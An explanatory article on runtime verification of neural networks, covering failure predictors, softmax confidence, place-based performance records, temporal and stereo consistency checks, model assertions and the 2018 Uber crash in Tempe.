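# Runtime verification of neural networks: checking a deployed network against past experience and for inconsistencies

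## What it means to verify a neural network while it runs

Runtime verification of neural networks means checking a network's outputs while the network is in use. A neural network learns its task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Cars use such networks to find pedestrians in camera images, and factories use them to inspect welds. Even a good network is sometimes wrong, and when it produces an answer, nobody knows whether that answer is correct. A runtime monitor runs beside the deployed network and accepts or flags each output. Since the correct answer is unavailable, the monitor needs other evidence. It can use a record of past experience, such as earlier failures, or current inconsistencies, such as an object that vanishes between two video frames.

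### Checking a program against a written rule

The term "runtime verification" comes from work on ordinary software, where computer scientists have used it since a workshop in 2001 for a way of checking programs. The method starts from a specification, a precise statement of what a program may and may not do. In one textbook case, a Java program may ask for the next item in a list only after checking that there is one. The monitor for this rule is a simple machine with a few states that receives the program's calls one by one and raises an alarm when the program requests an item without the check. Tools generally derive such a monitor automatically from the specification, as *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) describes.

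Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) contrast this with model checking, which explores every possible run of a model of the system in advance. Runtime verification checks only the run that actually happens (the execution trace), so it works even without a model. But the monitor has observed only the beginning of a run that may go on indefinitely, so its verdict can be true, false or inconclusive. In the list example, one request without a check makes the verdict permanently false. If the program has kept the rule so far, the verdict is inconclusive, because the program may still break the rule later.

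### What is missing for a neural network

The "false" verdict in that example is certain because the monitor has both the rule and the event that broke it, but a monitor checking a network that recognises people has neither.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, thought that writing the rule, or specification, might be impossible for some tasks. They asked what one would look like for a module that tells humans from other objects. One can demand in plain English that the module find every pedestrian, but to check this on a given image, a monitor would have to know where the pedestrians are. *CAMUS* (2019), a paper on specifying perception systems using simulators, points out that extracting this from the image without mistakes would already solve the original problem.

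The correct answer for an input is its ground truth. In tests it is available, because people have labelled the images. In operation it is absent. For Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, this is what sets perception apart: a classical monitor can often read the state of the system, and that state is the ground truth, whereas no perception monitor can look up whether an object exists. It cannot directly detect a missed object, a ghost object, a wrong class or a wrong size. Cheng and his co-authors list four indirect routes:

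- comparing the prediction with another sensor;
- applying domain knowledge, such as Newton's laws;
- comparing successive predictions over time;
- inspecting the decision mechanism inside the network.

Seshia and his co-authors proposed working around the missing rule by specifying the whole system instead of the learned component. "Keep a minimum distance from every object" is a good rule for a car, and it does not refer to a network. But something has to measure the distance. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where this is easy, in which a factory robot compares its braking distance with the distance a laser measures to the nearest obstacle. In traffic the laser is not enough. It does not distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car must stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it should slow down slightly,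 and a car that stops for everything is hardly usable. The camera image contains the difference, but it takes a network to extract it, so the safety rule then depends on the output of the component that is in doubt.

Classical theory includes a related problem called diagnosis, in which an observer has to infer a fault it cannot see. In one of Bollig's examples, a system emits the signal *p* at every step and at some point suffers a hidden error. If the system later switches to the signal *r*, an observer who sees *r* can conclude that an error has occurred. If it keeps emitting *p*, faulty and healthy runs look identical and no monitor can tell them apart. A neural network probably makes both detectable and undetectable errors, and nobody has a model of the network that would let them determine which errors a monitor could detect.

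### Layers, activations and the verdict

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. A network with *L* layers computes f^L(…f²(f¹(x))…) in the notation of Cheng and colleagues. The first layer takes the input x, such as the pixels of an image, and each later layer takes the output of the one before. Each layer consists of neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the result, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is the neuron's activation, and the activations of one layer form a vector. The last layer of a classifier has one neuron for each class, and its raw scores are called logits.

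A monitor can read any of these layers, but it cannot easily apply a hand-written rule to them, because a safety engineer does not know what value a given neuron should have. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why monitors for learned components had to become data-driven.

The monitor usually reaches its verdict by comparing a score with a threshold. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) defines a function g that assigns each input x a confidence g(x). If g(x) is at least τ, the network's prediction passes; otherwise the monitor holds it back. Each test input has a failure label, which is 1 if the predicted class differs from the true one and 0 if not, and a good g is low where the label is 1. Engineers can set τ using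 a calibration set, which is data kept aside for the purpose. A flag is therefore a guess that the output is wrong, a much weaker verdict than "false" in classical runtime verification.

Designers must decide separately what the system does after the monitor raises a flag. In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) add a controller that combines the network's prediction with the monitor's verdict to compute a "safe output". The usual choices are to switch to a simpler controller that doesn't use the network, hand control to a person, or stop. Ferreira and colleagues see problems with all three. For many tasks, a simple controller that needs no learned perception is hard to build. A human driver may take over too late, and emergency braking on a motorway is itself dangerous.

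How quickly a monitor detects an error also matters. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres between frames from a camera that delivers ten per second, so if a monitor needs five frames to notice a missed pedestrian, the car travels about seven metres in that time. However, Kaakai and Raffi argue that in a well-designed system no single wrong prediction leads directly to a catastrophe, and that persistent failures are the greater worry.

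### Counting false alarms and misses

A monitor can err by flagging a correct output, which is a false alarm, or by accepting a wrong one, which is a miss. For example, if a network makes 10,000 predictions, of which 200 are wrong, and a monitor flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, there will be 490 false alarms and 40 misses.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 160 | 40 | 200 |
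| Right predictions | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Recall, the share of wrong outputs that the monitor flags, is 80%. Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, is 160 out of 650, or about 25%. About three in four alarms are false, even though the monitor flags only 5% of correct predictions, because correct predictions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. If the network were wrong 20% of the time, the same monitor would raise 1,600 justified alarms and 400 false ones over the same number of outputs, a precision of 80%.

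The monitor in the table is still useful, because 0.4% of the outputs it accepts are wrong, compared with 2% without it. Whether that justifies 490 needless interventions depends on the consequences of an intervention. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes the aim as increasing safety without reducing availability, the share of time in which the system can do its job.

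Plain accuracy is a poor measure here, because the monitor in the table is right in 94.7% of cases, while one that never flagged anything would be right in 98%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of failures flagged and the share of successes accepted. It is 87.5% for the monitor in the table and 50% for one that never flags anything.

All these figures depend on the threshold. To compare monitors without choosing one, researchers mostly report AUROC, the chance that the monitor scores a random wrong case above a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate of errors, so it would be the same for the network with 2% errors and the one with 20%, even though precision rises from 25% to 80%. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) does reflect this difference. Jaeger and colleagues prefer a third summary,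 the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the error rate among accepted outputs over all thresholds. It also improves when the network itself is more accurate, which makes sense if the goal is fewer undetected errors.

For tasks other than classification, the evaluator first has to decide what counts as a wrong output. A predicted steering angle is always a little off, as Ferreira and colleagues note, so the monitor's measured quality depends on how large an error the evaluator accepts.

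### Past experience, inconsistency and uncertainty

*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) sorts monitors for robot vision into three families. Monitoring by past experience uses recorded successes and failures, typically to train a second network that predicts when the main one will fail. It can also use earlier visits to the same place. For example, a robot can hand back control on a stretch of road where its pedestrian detector is likely to do badly, based on previous trips. Monitoring by inconsistency looks for outputs that cannot all be right, such as a car detected in one camera's image but not in a neighbouring camera's. Monitoring by uncertainty uses an estimate of how uncertain a prediction is, often produced by the network itself.

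The survey also classifies the same papers by whether the monitor uses the network's input, activations or output, and by how the monitor is trained. Explicit monitors learn from examples of the network's successes and failures, and implicit monitors do not. A failure predictor that receives the same camera image as the network is explicit and works on the input. The comparison of two cameras is implicit and works on the output.

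These families overlap. Activation monitors record how neurons behaved in training and flag inputs that produce unfamiliar values. Rahman and colleagues class them under inconsistency, because the prediction for a flagged input is inconsistent with the training data, but they could equally be classed under past experience, because they rely on a record of training. The survey also puts the detection of out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike the training data) under uncertainty, although many such detectors make the same kind of comparison. The overlap remains in newer schemes. Dario and colleagues separate unusual inputs from inputs that the network gets wrong, but acknowledge that the methods for detecting the two are often the same. Asking what a monitor compares the present output with is usually more informative than asking which family it belongs to.

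### The baseline: softmax confidence

Uncertainty scores are the baseline for the other two families, because the simplest one takes almost no extra computation. A classifier turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum over all classes, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The highest probability is the softmax confidence, and a monitor can flag every prediction whose confidence falls below a threshold. More elaborate scores come from running the network repeatedly with some neurons randomly switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) or measuring how much several separately trained networks disagree (an ensemble). Both methods take several times as much computation.

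Softmax confidence is a misleading measure of how likely a network is to be right. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a classifier of handwritten digits was wrong on 1.69% of test images. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 86%, and its confidence on random noise was 91%. Cheng and colleagues gave a digit classifier 10,000 pictures of clothing, and it classified about 4,000 of them as some digit with a confidence of 0.95 or more. One cause is the exponential in the softmax formula, which turns modest differences between logits into large differences in probability. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) identifies another cause in the structure of the network. A ReLU network is piecewise linear,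 so far from the training data the gap between the top logit and the rest nearly always keeps growing with distance, and the confidence approaches 1. The problem persists in *ShiftGuard* (2026), where an image classifier with 92.4% accuracy had a mean confidence of 98.1%.

However, a monitor only needs confidence to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. If wrong answers average 86% confidence and right ones lie mostly above 99%, a threshold in between works well enough. Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained an AUROC of 0.97 on the digits, but the AUPR for errors was only 0.48, again because errors were rare. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes where the network was wrong 20.7% of the time, AUROC fell to 0.87 and AUPR rose to 0.62.

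Softmax confidence is a crude score, but it has proved hard to beat. When Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from four research communities on corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes and entirely new classes, it performed best overall. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested an inconsistency check that alters each image slightly in six ways and records whether the predicted label stays the same. On clean images, the check detected errors less well than softmax confidence in every family of models. For one group of networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower and it required 8 to 15 times as much computation.

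Other monitors can help where softmax confidence falls short. Softmax confidence is a single number, and *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) calculates that for one common image network with 768 features, small changes in 767 independent directions leave that number practically unchanged. Softmax confidence also fails when something has corrupted the confidence itself. On images that an attacker had altered to fool the classifier, Kalita and Singh's consistency score separated altered from clean inputs with an AUROC of 0.83. Softmax confidence reached only 0.37, which is worse than guessing, because the network tended to be more confident on the altered images than on the clean ones.

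## 2012 to 2021: learning from recorded failures and from places visited before

Between 2012 and 2021, researchers in computer vision and robotics developed both forms of monitoring based on past experience. One uses models trained on a system's recorded failures, and the other uses records of how well the system performed in particular places. Much of the work on places came from the University of Oxford.

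### Training a second model on the first one's mistakes

Building a failure predictor takes four steps:

1. Run the monitored network on data for which the ground truth is available.
2. Compare each output with the ground truth and mark it right or wrong. If outputs can be partly right, this requires a measure of quality and a cut-off.
3. Train a second model to predict the mark from information that will also exist in operation, such as the input, the network's activations or its output.
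4. Choose a threshold for the predicted chance of failure, above which the monitor raises a flag.

The marks should come from data that the monitored network did not train on. Suppose a network classifies 99.9% of 50,000 training images correctly, but only 90% of 50,000 new ones. The training images then provide 50 failures to learn from, and the new ones provide 5,000. A predictor trained on the training images would also learn that the network almost never fails. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, 2018) therefore split about 150,000 driving sequences into three equal parts. They trained the driving network on one part and the failure predictor on another, then tested both on the third.

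*Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) answers the objection that if a second model can tell when the first is wrong, engineers could presumably have used the same information to improve the first. Some vision systems don't learn from data, so they can't be retrained. When a system has a vast number of possible outputs, as when it labels every pixel of an image, knowing that one output is wrong does little to identify the right one. Training also usually rewards a classifier for correct labels without making its confidence a reliable guide to its errors. The objection is strongest for yes/no classifiers, because anyone who knew that such a classifier was wrong could reverse its answer. Even then, a predicted 40% chance of error is a useful warning, though too low to justify reversing the answer.

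### Judging poses and photographs

An early monitor of this kind checked programs that estimate people's poses in pictures, including film stills. In *Has My Algorithm Succeeded?*, Jammalamadaka, Zisserman and colleagues (2012) used four such programs, none of them a neural network, which draw a stick figure of the head, torso and arms over each person. They measured how far the ends of the figure's limbs lay from those in a hand-drawn figure, converted the total into an error between 0 and 1, and counted the figure as correct if the error was below 0.3. Only 10% to 17% of the figures in the test images met this standard.

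The monitor, called an evaluator, was a linear classifier with 59 inputs. Forty-nine came from the pose program's output and mainly described how widely the program spread its probability over possible positions for each limb. The other ten described the part of the image around the person, including its brightness, how far it extended beyond the edge of the picture and how much other people overlapped it. The evaluator reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.56 to 0.82 for the programs' own scores. The largest gain was 0.34, for a program whose own score was little better than guessing, while the most accurate program gained only 0.03. These figures include image regions with no person in them, which seem to be easier to reject, since the evaluator's AUROC was 0.77 to 0.89 without them.

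Zhang and colleagues built ALERT, a monitor independent of the system it checked. In its basic form, it used only the input image, described by 14 standard measures of features such as colour and texture, so it could reject an unsuitable image before the main system ran. The same design worked for labelling pixels, finding vanishing points and predicting how memorable a photograph is. However, where the monitored system produced a confidence score, that score was often the better predictor of failure. Adding the two scores predicted failure better than either alone, so the image must have contained some information that the confidence score did not capture. ALERT outperformed confidence in most tests on classifiers for attributes such as "striped" when the images showed categories absent from the classifiers' training data.

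To measure the benefit of a warning, Zhang and colleagues gave the system one point for a right answer, deducted half a point for a wrong one and gave nothing when it declined to answer. The size of the penalty determines how likely an answer must be to be right before the system should give it. If a wrong answer loses C points and an answer is right with probability p, answering scores p − (1 − p)C on average, which is positive when p is greater than C/(1 + C). The system should therefore answer whenever p exceeds one third if C is 0.5, but only when p exceeds 0.9 if C is 9. ALERT's benefit depended heavily on C. In one of six applications it raised the score for any C between 0.14 and 9, but in another only between 0.41 and 0.67. Outside that range, the system did at least as well by always answering or never answering.

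The paper also reports that ALERT increased a system's points by a factor of up to seven, but this is inconsistent with its statement that 65% of answers counted as right. At that rate, an unmonitored system would earn 0.65 − 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.475 points per image, and a perfect monitor could raise this only to 0.65. The factor of seven would be possible if 65% of the answers were wrong.

### Drones and cars

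Robotics researchers call a perception system's ability to predict its own errors introspection. *Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) tested it on a drone flying through dense forest. Software estimated depth from a single forward camera, and a planner chose among 78 candidate paths, each five metres long. To avoid labelling images by hand, the team added a stereo camera on the flights that gathered data. It calculated depth from the difference between two lenses' views, and the team treated its results as ground truth. Each image's score was the share of candidate paths that the single-camera system had correctly classed as clear or blocked. The team recorded 60,000 images in summer and winter and used 50,000 for training. They kept continuous stretches of video together when dividing the images, so that the validation images would not closely resemble the training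 images.

The predictor combined two neural networks, one for the current frame and one for the apparent motion between frames. If its failure score exceeded 0.5, the drone abandoned its plan and moved sideways, up or down for three seconds without rotating, because sudden rotation and poor exposure were known to spoil the depth estimates. With the monitor, the drone flew about 1,000 metres on average before the pilot had to intervene, significantly further than without it. Part of the improvement came from the emergency manoeuvres, which the team had designed by hand for known failures.

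Daftry's monitor assessed each image as a whole. *IVOA* (2019), a monitor for obstacle avoidance, assessed small patches separately, so it could identify where a robot might have missed an obstacle or detected one that was not there.

Hecker and colleagues wanted warnings early enough for a human driver to take over. Their driving network predicted steering angle and speed from a front camera, and they counted a failure when either value differed too much from the human driver's. The failure predictor estimated whether this would happen within the next two seconds. They then calculated how handing over to a person at predicted failures would compare with doing so at regular intervals, if the person drove for the same fixed share of the time. The table gives the safety gains they reported for three definitions of failure.

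| Share of time driven by a person | Off by 5° or 2 km/h | Off by 7° or 3 km/h | Off by 10° or 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +6.9% | +23.1% | +52.5% |
| 25% | +19.0% | +64.7% | +153.7% |
| 40% | +34.9% | +116.2% | +349.9% |

The predictor also did better than an uncertainty score from Monte Carlo dropout. It worked best for large deviations, possibly because noise in the recordings affects small ones more. The word "safety" overstates what the table measures, because a failure here means only that the network and the driver did different things. Many failures happened at junctions, where the network had no route information and could not know which way the driver would turn, and a wrong guess there is not necessarily dangerous.

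### Predicting the accuracy of an object detector

An object detector makes many predictions for each image, so marking its whole output right or wrong does not work well. The standard score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses objects, reports objects that do not exist or draws boxes in the wrong place. In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (2020), Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub trained a classifier to predict whether the mAP of a single image would fall below a threshold. The classifier used summary statistics of the activations in the last convolutional layer of the detector's backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image.

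AUROC was between 0.795 and 0.902 when all the images came from one dataset, and between 0.587 and 0.856 when the researchers tested on a different dataset. The lowest value was for a detector trained on the driving dataset BDD and tested on another, KITTI. The paper reports that the monitor flagged 81.4% of the poor frames in this case, but it must also have raised a false alarm on at least 28% of the good ones. This is because AUROC must be at least the recall times the share of good frames accepted, so that share can be at most 0.587/0.814, or 72%.

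The same researchers changed the design in *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020). The mAP can jump between neighbouring frames for trivial reasons, such as a slight change of viewpoint, which causes false alarms. The new monitor therefore predicted the mAP over ten successive frames and raised an alarm when the prediction was below 0.4. It also used activations from all the backbone's convolutional layers. The researchers trained the detector and the monitor on different datasets and tested both on a third. This resembles deployment more closely, because a car will meet conditions that neither model was trained on.

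The monitor's AUROC was between 0.860 and 0.929 across two detectors and four combinations of datasets. A simpler monitor that used the same ten-frame windows but only the last layer's activations reached 0.560 to 0.746, so the additional layers probably account for much of the improvement. The multi-layer monitor took 3.3 milliseconds to run, compared with 28 for the detector. For one combination, the paper gives inconsistent figures, reporting that the monitor caught 95.3% of poor windows at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but also that catching 95% required a rate of 10.9%. The advantage over the simpler monitor is far larger than this discrepancy. A more practical limitation is that the score for a ten-frame window can look acceptable even if the detector has missed a pedestrian.

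### Records tied to a place

Many robots travel the same routes repeatedly, and some causes of failure stay in one place, such as a shop window full of mannequins. *Know Your Limits* (Churchill, Tong and colleagues, 2015) applied this to localisation, the task of working out where the robot is. In Teach and Repeat, a person first drives the robot along a route, and the robot later follows it by comparing its camera images with a stored map. The comparison fails if the robot strays too far from the taught path. Churchill and his colleagues added to the map a model of how well localisation was likely to work at each place.

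This took several teaching runs, as the survey by Rahman and colleagues points out, and the model did not work on any other route because it used position as an input. *Off the Beaten Track* (Dequaire and colleagues, 2016) replaced position with the appearance of the scene. Its model learned in one area how far a robot could stray before losing track of its position, and could then predict the safe corridor in similar areas where the robot had not yet repeated a route.

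Hawke and colleagues (2015), whose work the same survey describes, used repeat visits to improve a pedestrian detector rather than to assess it. They used several filters to find false detections from a drive, then retrained the detector on these before the next trip through the same place, without the manual labelling that such retraining normally requires.

At Oxford, Gurău, Tong and Posner (2016) used a robot's past performance at each place to decide whether it could drive itself there. For each place, they kept a performance record of estimates of how well the robot's pedestrian detector had worked over time. A probabilistic model used this record to predict how well the detector would work on the next visit. Under a scheme called "autonomy on offer", the robot drove itself only where confidence in its performance was high, and a person drove everywhere else.

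The prediction needs to be probabilistic because some records are much longer than others. Laplace's rule of succession, used here only as an illustration, estimates the chance of success after s successes in n visits as (s + 1)/(n + 2). A place with three successes in three visits gets 0.80, and a place with 29 in 30 gets 0.94. If autonomy requires a 90% chance of success, the robot may drive itself at the second place but not at the first, even though the first has a perfect record. Such a system offers little autonomy at first and more as its records grow.

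A detector's performance on a street on sunny afternoons may not predict its performance there on a rainy evening. In *Learn from experience*, Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017) therefore compared a model based on place alone with one that also left out past visits when the place had looked different. The second model's predictions were more accurate. Neither model can help on a first visit, and both need some way of judging how well the detector did on earlier visits.

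### Rare failures, new failures and later methods

Failure predictors need many examples of failure, but the worst failures are rare. *Introspective Perception* and *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* got their labels cheaply, from a second camera and a human driver, but neither source makes crashes more common. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) dealt with this by splitting the prediction in two. Learning p(f | z), the probability of a navigation failure f given an image z, directly from examples would take too much data. The paper instead used

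p(f | z) = ∫ p(f | φ) p(φ | z) dφ,

where φ stands for features that describe likely errors of perception. Errors in estimating depth are much more common than collisions, so there is plenty of data for learning p(φ | z). Only the link from perception errors to navigation failures, p(f | φ), has to be learned from the rare events.

A predictor may also miss kinds of failure that were absent from its training data. The best evidence among the studies here is the drop in AUROC to as low as 0.587 on an unfamiliar dataset. The monitor built by Daftry and colleagues did flag open ground, which was absent from its training data. But this was one observation from a test flight, and they had no ground truth in flight to confirm that the depth estimates there were bad.

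The marks also apply to only one version of one network. If engineers retrain it, it will make different mistakes, and they may have to collect new marks. Hecker and colleagues therefore claimed to predict failures only for their own driving model, and offered their method for training new predictors for other models.

In *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman (2023) still listed performance prediction, past experience, confidence and inconsistency as the four main approaches. A year later, Ferreira and colleagues observed that a significant part of research on monitoring neural networks concerned out-of-distribution inputs. Monitors for such inputs are easier to build because they do not need recorded failures, but a network can sometimes handle an unusual input correctly. By 2026, researchers were also training failure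 predictors for robot policies and language models.

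## 2018 to 2022: checking outputs against time, other sensors and known constraints

On 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving Uber car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to the final report of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never classified her as a pedestrian. At most one of those labels could be right, so a monitor could have detected an error from the changes in label, without knowing what she was. This kind of check compares a system's outputs with each other, so it needs no record of earlier failures.

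The changes of label affected the software's predictions of movement, which combined an object's earlier positions with a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. The software gave unknown objects no goal, so it assumed that they would stay where they were. The table lists what the car recorded. All the labels after the first relied on lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

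| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
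| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

Nobody tested a consistency check in this investigation. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. In a simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But that version also recognised the woman as a pedestrian and allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so the simulation does not show what keeping the history would have achieved by itself. There was probably time for an automatic warning to the person in the driver's seat, who was watching a television show on her phone. The label had changed twice by 4.2 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully about two seconds before impact could have stopped in time. Whether such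 a warning would have been usable depends on how often the software also relabelled harmless objects on an ordinary drive.

### Carrying detections from one image to the next

An object that disappears from a detector's output is at least as worrying as one whose label changes. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) built a system to find cars that a detector had missed. They did not look for false detections, partly because test drivers notice those more easily, when the car brakes or swerves for no reason.

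Their check over time has four steps:

1. A tracker, which follows a patch of the image from frame to frame, predicts where each object detected earlier should now be.
2. The system matches the predicted boxes with the detector's boxes in the current frame. Two boxes match only if the area they share is at least half of the area they cover together.
3. Each predicted box without a match becomes a candidate for a missed car.
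4. A classifier decides whether the candidate is a real miss.

The stereo version compares detections from two cameras mounted side by side. An algorithm calculates the disparity, which is how far each pixel shifts between the two views. The system then moves each box from the right-hand image by the median disparity inside it and compares the result with the boxes in the left-hand image. Tracking and disparity don't depend on recognising an object, so both can work on a car that the detector has missed.

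Many candidates are not real misses. Trackers drift, disparity errors put boxes in the wrong place, and a car visible to one camera may be hidden from the other. A false detection in one image also produces a false candidate in the other. The classifier therefore receives 11 measurements, including the candidate's position, size, confidence and overlap with other boxes. For the check over time, it also receives the length of the track. It is trained on candidates labelled right or wrong using ground truth, so this system is partly a failure predictor of the kind described in the previous section.

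The researchers recorded 80,655 stereo pairs in a video game, at ten pairs per second. They trained the classifier on 12 of the 104 sequences and tested it on the other 92. They also tested the system, without retraining it, on KITTI, a set of real street scenes. The table shows average precision, which averages precision over all levels of recall, for three detectors in order of increasing accuracy. "All" means flagging every candidate, so its average precision is the share of candidates that were real misses.

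| Detector | Test data | Time, all | Time, classifier | Stereo, all | Stereo, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Game | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| SSD | KITTI | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | Game | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Faster R-CNN | KITTI | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RRC | Game | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| RRC | KITTI | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

These are good results, but recall here covers only the real misses among the candidates, so it leaves out missed cars that never became candidates. Another test in the same paper gives a better idea of how many there were. The researchers added the cars they found to each detector's output on KITTI and calculated F1, a combined measure of precision and recall. It rose from 69.6% to 73.9% for SSD, from 80.2% to 81.0% for Faster R-CNN and from 84.0% to 87.5% for RRC. If SSD had made no false detections,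 these F1 scores would mean that it found 53% of the cars before the addition and 59% after, so most of the cars it missed would still have been missing.

The two checks flagged mostly different misses. With RRC on KITTI, the check over time flagged 1,335 misses and the stereo check flagged 1,509, including 493 that both flagged. Computing the measurements and running the classifier took 5 milliseconds per frame, not counting the tracker or the stereo matching.

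Ramanagopal and colleagues also plotted flagged misses on a map of Oxford. Some junctions had about twice as many per frame as others that looked similar. The method could therefore supply the performance records that place-based monitors need, without anyone labelling the images.

### Model assertions

Programmers have long put assertions into ordinary code. An assertion is a condition, such as "this list is not empty", that the program checks as it runs. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues extended the practice to learned models, first at a workshop in 2018 and then in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020). A model assertion is any function that takes a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, where zero means no problem was detected. Someone who knows the task can write one without understanding the network.

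The standard example concerns flickering, where a detector finds a car in one frame, loses it in the next and finds it again. Stanford DAWN's *Model Assertions as a Tool for Quality Assurance and Improving ML Models* (2019) gives a version in code. For one car box in the current frame, it amounts to this:

1. Look for a similar box in the previous frame. If there is one, continue from that box to the frame before it, and so on for up to nine frames.
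2. If a frame has no similar box, keep searching the older frames in the window.
3. If an older frame does contain one, the car was there, vanished and came back, so raise a flag.
4. If no older frame contains one, treat the car as new and raise no flag.

This assertion fires only once the detector finds the car again, because it needs a box to start from. If the detector never finds the car again, the assertion never fires. This limitation hardly matters when searching recorded video for errors, but it matters a great deal on the road. The tracker used by Ramanagopal and colleagues can produce a candidate in the same frame where the detector loses the car.

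Kang and colleagues tested six assertions, each written in at most 60 lines of code. For each assertion, they manually checked 50 randomly chosen flagged cases to see whether the model's output was wrong.

| Assertion | What it flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | A vehicle vanishes and returns within a short time | 96% |
| Appear | A vehicle is present for an implausibly short time | 88% |
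| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| Agree | Lidar and camera detections do not match | 98% |
| ECG | A heart-rhythm classification changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 100% |
| News | A face within one television scene changes identity, gender or hair colour | 100% |

In the remaining flicker and appear cases, the program that links boxes across frames had made the mistake, and the detector had not.

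These percentages come from small samples. An assertion with a true precision of 94% would be right in all 50 sampled cases about one time in 22. The models were also wrong unusually often. The camera detector had a mean average precision (mAP) of only 0.34 on the street video and 0.11 on the driving data, and the television footage came from segments already known to be problematic. With a better model, a larger proportion of the same assertions' alarms would probably be false.

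The paper reports recall for human labelling errors but not for the models' errors. A labelling company drew 469 boxes on street images and gave 32 of them the wrong class. An assertion that an object should keep the same label across frames caught four of the 32. A labeller who mistakes a van for a truck may well do so in every frame, which leaves no inconsistency for the assertion to detect.

Assertions can catch errors that a monitor flagging low confidence would accept. For some of the errors they found in the street video, the detector's confidence was around the 94th percentile of all its boxes.

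Flagged cases are also useful for retraining. For flickering, a simple rule can fill in the missing box from its position in neighbouring frames. Retraining on 1,000 more frames, 750 of which had triggered the flicker assertion, raised mAP on the street video from 0.34 to 0.50 without new human labels. Kang and colleagues had not thoroughly tested assertions in real-time systems, so there is stronger evidence for using them to find errors afterwards than to stop a car.

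Writing assertions by hand also proved hard, even though the programs are short. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, report that users at a centre developing self-driving cars struggled to specify errors exactly and to set severity scores so that a higher score meant a more likely error. With their replacement, Fixy, the user specifies only which quantities to measure, such as an object's volume or speed. Fixy learns from existing labels how common each value is, so it treats 30 mph as a likely speed for a car and 300 mph as an unlikely one.

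The user then chooses what to look for. An unlikely track, such as a box with an odd size and speed, may be a false detection. To find objects that human labellers missed, Fixy searches for tracks that the model detects consistently and that have ordinary measurements but no human label. In searches for errors in two driving datasets, it reached a recall of up to 75%, and its precision at finding label errors was about twice that of hand-written assertions. Those searches used recorded data and included human labels among the sources they compared, which a car on the road doesn't have.

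### A second sensor or a mirrored image

For the "agree" assertion, the program projects the lidar detector's three-dimensional boxes onto the camera image and counts those that overlap no box from the camera detector. The simple version that Kang and colleagues print does not count cars that the camera detector finds but the lidar detector misses.

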